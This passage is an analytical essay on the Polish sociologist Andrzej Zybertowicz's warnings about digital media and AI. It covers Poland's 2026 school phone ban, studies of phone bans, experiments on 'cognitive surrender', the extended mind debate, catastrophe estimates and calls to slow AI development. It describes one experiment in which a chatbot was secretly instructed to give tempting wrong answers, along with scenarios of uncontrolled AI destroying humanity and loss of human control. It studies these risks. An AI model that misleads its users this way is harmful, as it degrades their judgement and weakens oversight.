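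Rosińska herself thinks whole communities have to change together. She takes the idea from the American writer Rod Dreher, whose *The Benedict Option* describes Christians who live near one another, trade together and run their own schools and libraries. She would also teach children to understand cyberspace, and make sure that enough other children were raised the same way to form a full circle of friends. She wonders, though, how anyone would persuade church members to do it. The students' answers suggest that the principle does not depend on religion, since any group large enough to contain a child's friends would work, including the school most children already attend.

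### Phones in Polish schools

Poland has now applied the idea there. Since 1 September 2026, pupils in all primary schools, public and private, may not use phones or other devices that communicate or record, and this includes breaks and after-school care. MEN's *Szkoła podstawowa bez smartfonów*, the education ministry's guide for head teachers, lists three exceptions:

- a teacher may allow a device for lessons, tests or urgent contact with parents;
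- the head may allow one for a pupil whose illness, disability or other special need requires it;
- any pupil may use one to report an immediate danger.

Schools cannot forbid pupils to bring phones, because children need them on the way home. Schools have until 31 December to adapt their statutes, and their old rules on phones stay in force until they do. The law also covers preschools, but upper secondary schools may choose between a ban and other rules, according to the Warsaw school inspectorate's *Przewodniki o ustawie regulującej korzystanie z telefonów w szkołach i przedszkolach*. Most pupils over 15 are therefore outside the compulsory ban.

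The ban's political support fits poorly with Zybertowicz's view that a digitally weakened society cannot act on its problems. Nasz Dziennik's *Sejmowa komisja poparła projekt ws. zakazu smartfonów w szkołach* (2026) reports that the parliamentary education committee backed the bill unanimously. Cieśla's *Ostatnie dzwonki* (2026) reports that President Karol Nawrocki, who won office with the support of Law and Justice, the main opposition party, signed it on 30 July. But the ban does the platforms little harm, and the education minister, Barbara Nowacka, told the committee that more than half of schools already restricted phones and that the change would not drastically alter the world.

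She was probably right to be modest. *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing, phone use, and social media use* (Goodyear et al., 2025) compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 20 English schools that barred recreational phone use and 10 that allowed it at some times or places. Pupils at the stricter schools spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during the school day, but not significantly less over the whole day or week. Their mental well-being differed by about half a point on a scale from 14 to 70, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Pupils who used their phones more did report worse well-being and sleep. Because the study observed the schools at only one point in time, it could not rule out that schools with more troubled pupils had adopted stricter rules.

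Bans may do more for learning. Sungu, Choudhury and Bjerre-Nielsen (2025), in *Removing Phones from Classrooms Improves Academic Performance*, ran a randomised trial with nearly 17,000 students at Indian colleges. Collecting phones before class raised grades by 0.086 standard deviations, and weaker students gained most, as one would expect from Burdziej's argument. Well-being did not change significantly. It is not known whether Polish twelve-year-olds will respond like Indian college students. When the Rzecznik Praw Dziecka, Poland's ombudsman for children, wrote to the ministry about phones, there were no Polish findings on how screens affect daily life at school.

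Zybertowicz does not appear to have taken a public position on the ban. In her report of the lecture, Wójcik-Brzezińska herself asks whether banning smartphones in schools would be the solution, but she gives no answer from him. In Skierniewice, he recommended training in critical thinking and using culture to strengthen social bonds. In Interia Biznes' *Telefony w szkołach to nie cały problem. RPD wskazuje na rodzinę*, the current ombudsman, Monika Horna-Cieślak, argues that the ban will be enough only if adults support it, because parents who can't put down their own phones are damaging their relationships with their children.

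## How the argument leads to his warnings about AI

Zybertowicz fears that AI will make up people's minds for them, whereas a smartphone can fill its owner's evening and still leave her to think for herself. He also fears that societies weakened by digital media will fail to control AI. The evidence for these two fears is very different.

### From offloading to surrender

In *Transhumanistyczne lalki, czyli kapitulacja* ("Transhumanist dolls, or surrender"), a column of 16 August, Zybertowicz and Zybertowicz (2026) write that people used to go for a walk to think over a difficult matter, but now open a chat and wait for an algorithm to think it over for them. They argue that people once used machines to relieve their memory but now let AI make their decisions. Besides asking for facts and routes, users ask it to put together their view of the world, explain other people's motives and advise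 them on love.

The column describes this as a move from cognitive offloading to cognitive surrender. Cognitive offloading is handing a mental task, such as remembering or calculating, to a tool. Someone who splits a restaurant bill with a calculator still decides what to divide and notices if the answer is absurd. Cognitive surrender is accepting an AI's answer without using one's own intuition or analysis.

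The idea of surrender comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which reports three experiments with 1,372 participants. The experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked on seven puzzles alone, while 238 others could consult a chatbot as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

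People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles and, when they did, followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. They were also more confident than the people working alone (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

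The 80% figure probably overstates surrender, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents before reading the same answer in the chat counts as having followed it. The drop of 14 percentage points compared with people working alone is a better measure of the damage. That figure includes puzzles on which participants never opened the chat, so the damage was probably larger when they did.

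Shaw and Nave then tried to change the result. A 30-second time limit lowered scores but did not change the pattern. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. People can therefore resist wrong advice when they have a reason to and can see their mistakes, but even this group followed most of it.

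These experiments support the column only in part. The puzzles have correct answers, but whether to leave one's husband does not. A woman who asks a chatbot about her marriage might think much harder than someone solving puzzles for a researcher, or she might trust the chatbot more because it talks like a friend. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, points out that Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like cues cause surrender. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is sometimes rational, because deferring to a system that is usually right can be the best policy.

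A single-session experiment can't show that anyone's abilities have declined, but evidence from schools comes closer. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they retained. Calculators, spreadsheets and search engines had made work faster without this loss, which the paper attributes to their leaving the reasoning to the student. The effect varied with age and supervision, which fits that explanation, but the pattern would be similar if students hurried because nobody was watching.

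A student who skips the practice fails to gain an ability, but Zybertowicz is mostly worried about people losing abilities they already had. Shaw and Nave cite the best example of such a loss: doctors who repeatedly relied on AI during endoscopies became worse at diagnosing without it.

### The extended mind

The column also gives the opposing view of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Their 1998 essay *The Extended Mind* describes Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, as other people would recall it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook serves as Otto's memory and is therefore part of his mind. Clark later called human beings "natural-born cyborgs". On this view, someone who thinks with a chatbot is using a tool to think, as people have done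 since they first counted on an abacus.

Clark and Chalmers thought that only some tools count as part of the user's mind. Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it without checking. He also wrote down its contents because he had once accepted them himself, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this last condition was necessary. A chatbot user who never checks an answer fully meets the trust condition, so the behaviour that Shaw and Nave call surrender would help make the chatbot part of the user's mind. But the user does not meet the last condition, because the chatbot provides conclusions the user has never reached. Whether Zybertowicz has a good reply to Clark and Chalmers depends largely on whether that condition matters.

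Taking the tool away would not settle the dispute. Otto would be lost without his notebook, but that would not mean the notebook had made him stupid. A more useful test is whether people can still tell a good answer from a bad one while using the tool. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, they often could not. A defender of the extended mind could reply that people are also bad at checking their own intuitions, since participants working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. This is a fair point, but participants did even worse with a faulty chatbot, and its errors may spread to more people than any one person's mistakes would.

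The answer probably depends on how people use AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people were less willing to admit ignorance when they had AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. But its results also suggest that the stakes help determine whether the advice replaces people's judgement or informs it. The AI was almost always wrong, so the study doesn't show whether the same would happen with one that is usually right.

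Some people sympathetic to the extended mind now attach conditions to it. *Position: AI as Part of Self* (2026) argues that AI can extend the mind only if person and machine regulate each other. Otherwise, the AI may filter what people consider before they start to deliberate, leaving them in control only in name. Zybertowicz could accept this and still maintain that most people do not use AI this carefully. To test that claim, researchers would have to follow ordinary users for years and measure how well they judge the AI's answers and how well they handle problems without it.

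### Losing control

Zybertowicz also fears that AI will outgrow human understanding while societies are in no condition to deal with it. In his essay for Teologia Polityczna, he writes that AI was supposed to solve humanity's hardest problems but may instead become the greatest multiplier of other threats. He calls it such a hard problem because nobody knows what AI may evolve into or how to stop the digital arms race. He believes our society cannot diagnose its problems, which would leave it badly placed to answer either question.

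In the Skierniewice interview of March 2025, he put the chance of getting through this phase without catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. Wójcik-Brzezińska does not report how he reached this figure. He referred readers to *Cyber kontra real* and to *AI Eksploracja*, a 2024 book in which he answers Katarzyna Zybertowicz's questions. He does not define catastrophe in the interview, and its introduction compares the danger to crossing a minefield without losing a leg, an injury people survive.

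In the essay he gives different figures, which he calls subjective. He gives about 3% to a painful path towards human well-being and about 60% to digital authoritarianism, with technological booms in some regions and collapse in others. In the third scenario, uncontrolled AI destroys or dehumanises humanity. He says its probability cannot be estimated but seems much higher than that of the good outcome. If the three scenarios cover every possibility, however, his other figures leave about 37% for it.

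The 3% and the 1 in 1,000 do not necessarily conflict, because even the good path in the essay involves shocks with millions of victims. But Zybertowicz gives no calculation for either figure, and both are best read as expressions of strong pessimism. Michalewski (2024), in *AI: Humanity's Doom or Salvation?*, raised a similar objection to an earlier lecture, in which Zybertowicz had said that no manufacturer would release an aircraft with a 10% risk of disaster. Michalewski, a techno-optimist who runs a recruitment software company, replied that nobody knew who had calculated this 10% for AI, or how, and that he thought it could not be calculated.

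Zybertowicz also said in the 2025 interview that no AI had yet made a scientific discovery of its own. His remark is now out of date, because AI systems produced new mathematical proofs in 2026.

In Skierniewice, Zybertowicz called for an institution comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and credited the idea to Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. *AI zaczyna być zagrożeniem jak atom. Potrzebne są podobne ograniczenia* (Chrabota, 2026), a newspaper essay, also argues that AI needs limits like those on the atom. The atomic agency's inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, which is feasible partly because such material is hard to make. AI models are easy to copy once trained, so an AI agency would probably have to monitor the chips and data centres used for training. Zybertowicz says that regulation depends on political will, which he believes the West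 could not summon before the war in Ukraine.

In the "Digital plague" column of 27 September 2026, Zybertowicz and Zybertowicz put more weight on competition, writing that the greatest threat is a technological race without sufficient safeguards. They take their account of the Black Death from the historian Barbara Tuchman, who wrote that it killed a third of the people between India and Iceland. They value her book as a study of how societies react to crises. The analogy works better for the size of the shock than for its cause, because nobody built the plague. A race can also be dangerous even if human abilities don't decline. Two governments full of clear-headed people may both refuse to slow down because each fears the other won't.

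### The Great Slowdown

Zybertowicz proposed his remedy before he wrote his columns on chatbots. In the interview on liberal democracy, Zybertowicz and Domarecki discuss the case for a technological moratorium, which he bases on his 2015 book. In *Cyber kontra real*, published in 2022, before ChatGPT, he calls it the Great Slowdown (*Wielkie Spowolnienie*). It would restrain waves of innovation that cause social shocks and sometimes cancel each other out. As Rosińska explains, he wants to keep technology within fixed and rather conservative limits, at least while society recovers, without stopping it altogether.

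His main reason is excess complexity. He compares society to the human body, whose memory, bones and resistance to sleeplessness work within certain limits. If technologies for enhancing people shift some of these limits, many other processes will no longer be coordinated, and people will understand even less of what is happening. He concludes that development can no longer proceed in too many fields at once (p. 300). He adds that the world's complexity already exceeds what individual minds can grasp and what human systems can regulate (p. 315).

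This argument is stronger than the one about declining attention because it doesn't depend on anyone having become less capable. If the world grows more complicated while people stay the same, they will understand a smaller share of it. But complexity alone does not show that everything must slow down. Few people understand how a power station works, and most manage well as long as engineers and inspectors understand it. Zybertowicz would also need to show that specialists can no longer cope.

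He doubts that people will choose the slowdown. On page 296 he says that someone must first use AI to start an "irresponsible little war" that kills a larger share of the population than the coronavirus did. He thinks humanity is not enlightened enough to reach agreement through scientific analysis and democratic negotiation alone. He means this as a prediction, not a wish, but the historical evidence for it is mixed. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer, largely because of scientific warnings, though those chemicals were much easier to replace than AI would be. Michalewski objects that wars have caused such catastrophes in almost every century and have taught people nothing. This is an overstatement, since governments founded the United Nations in response to the Second World War.

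Zybertowicz expects conscience to help people understand why they need the slowdown. He thinks Christianity supports conscience because it connects free will with conscious choice and responsibility, and includes a duty to use reason prudently. He also thinks that only communal instincts can reverse the damage, and that these need supernatural backing to last (p. 153). This is notable for a "Catholic agnostic", and he complains in the same book that the Church fails to see what technology is doing to people. The role of conscience is also unclear, because if only mass death can bring about the slowdown, conscience will come too late to prevent those deaths, though it might still shape what people do afterwards.

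Rosińska finds the idea "radically rational" but says it becomes far more fantastic once one asks how it would happen, under whose control and with whose consent. She hopes for a second volume with concrete advice for individuals and societies. She also doubts that the powers competing in space would accept limits. Her question about control is particularly hard for Zybertowicz, because whoever enforced a worldwide slowdown would need the kind of power he fears in the hands of the cyber-lords.

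He does not appear to have answered her directly, but his other texts contain parts of an answer. In the interview with Domarecki, he proposes slowing the spread of networked devices, creating institutions and places cut off from the network, and making life offline fashionable. A school or a town could begin this without a treaty. The agency he called for in 2025 is his closest answer on control. The good scenario in his essay also includes antitrust cases against the technology companies, a United Nations treaty on AI and a ban on personalised echo chambers. He admits that this would cause a recession, and he expects automation to cause mass unemployment, which would require a universal basic income. In the 2022 book, he asked what would become of people who received such an income but lost their source of dignity. He does not answer that question in the essay.

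Michalewski mainly objects that slowing technology also leads to deaths, because children are dying now of diseases that faster progress might cure. Zybertowicz can reply that he accepts AI in medical diagnosis and does not want a complete halt. But he gives no rule for deciding which technologies may continue at full speed, and without one, nobody can estimate how much harm the slowdown would do.

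### The calls to slow down in 2026

Four years after the book, some of the people he criticises also asked for a slowdown. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents able to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage could emerge within 6 to 12 months (Wedelek, *CEO Antropica uważa, że powinniśmy spowolnić tempo rozwoju AI*, 2026). He wanted a year or two to improve safety methods, outside evaluators with the same access as staff, and common limits on pace among companies in democratic countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him (PCh24.pl, *Musk, Altman i Amodei wzywają do spowolnienia rozwoju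 AI. Straszą komputerową superinteligencją*, 2026).

In his essay, Zybertowicz casts Altman and Musk as promoters of transhumanism, and he has long said that the makers of technology cannot see its wider effects. Altman and Musk's appeals suggest that they see at least some of these effects, and that they saw them before the kind of disaster he thought necessary. He could fairly answer that their appeals have not yet led to a slowdown.

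Amodei's reasons are also quite different from Zybertowicz's. Amodei wants time to make powerful AI safe, after which development could continue. In Zybertowicz's view, even a perfectly safe chatbot would do its users' thinking for them, and they might surrender to it more readily because it was trustworthy.

### Whether one warning needs the other

A reader can accept the warning about AI and reject the claim that digital media have made people less capable. The Polish economist Jakub Growiec (2025), in *Najlepszy z możliwych światów*, argues that AI may soon destroy humanity because nobody understands or controls what happens inside modern AI models, while their abilities keep improving as developers scale them up. This argument would be just as strong if digital media had not made people less capable. Conversely, a parent may believe that phones have ruined her son's concentration and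 still regard talk of AI catastrophe as science fiction.

Digital erosion could still make an AI catastrophe more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of someone building a dangerous AI system, and that societies would fail to contain it half the time. The risk of catastrophe is then 10%. If erosion raised the failure rate to three-quarters, the risk would be 15%. But nobody has measured whether societies have become worse at responding to dangers, or by how much, so Zybertowicz can't say how much erosion adds to the risk.

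The experiments on surrender link his two fears better than evidence about attention spans does. Keeping control of AI depends partly on people noticing when it is wrong, and Shaw and Nave's participants often missed its errors even in puzzles they could check with a little arithmetic. This is a problem whether or not people concentrated better in 1990. With money and immediate feedback, participants rejected wrong advice about twice as often, but people who supervise AI at work may not find out for months that an answer they approved was wrong.
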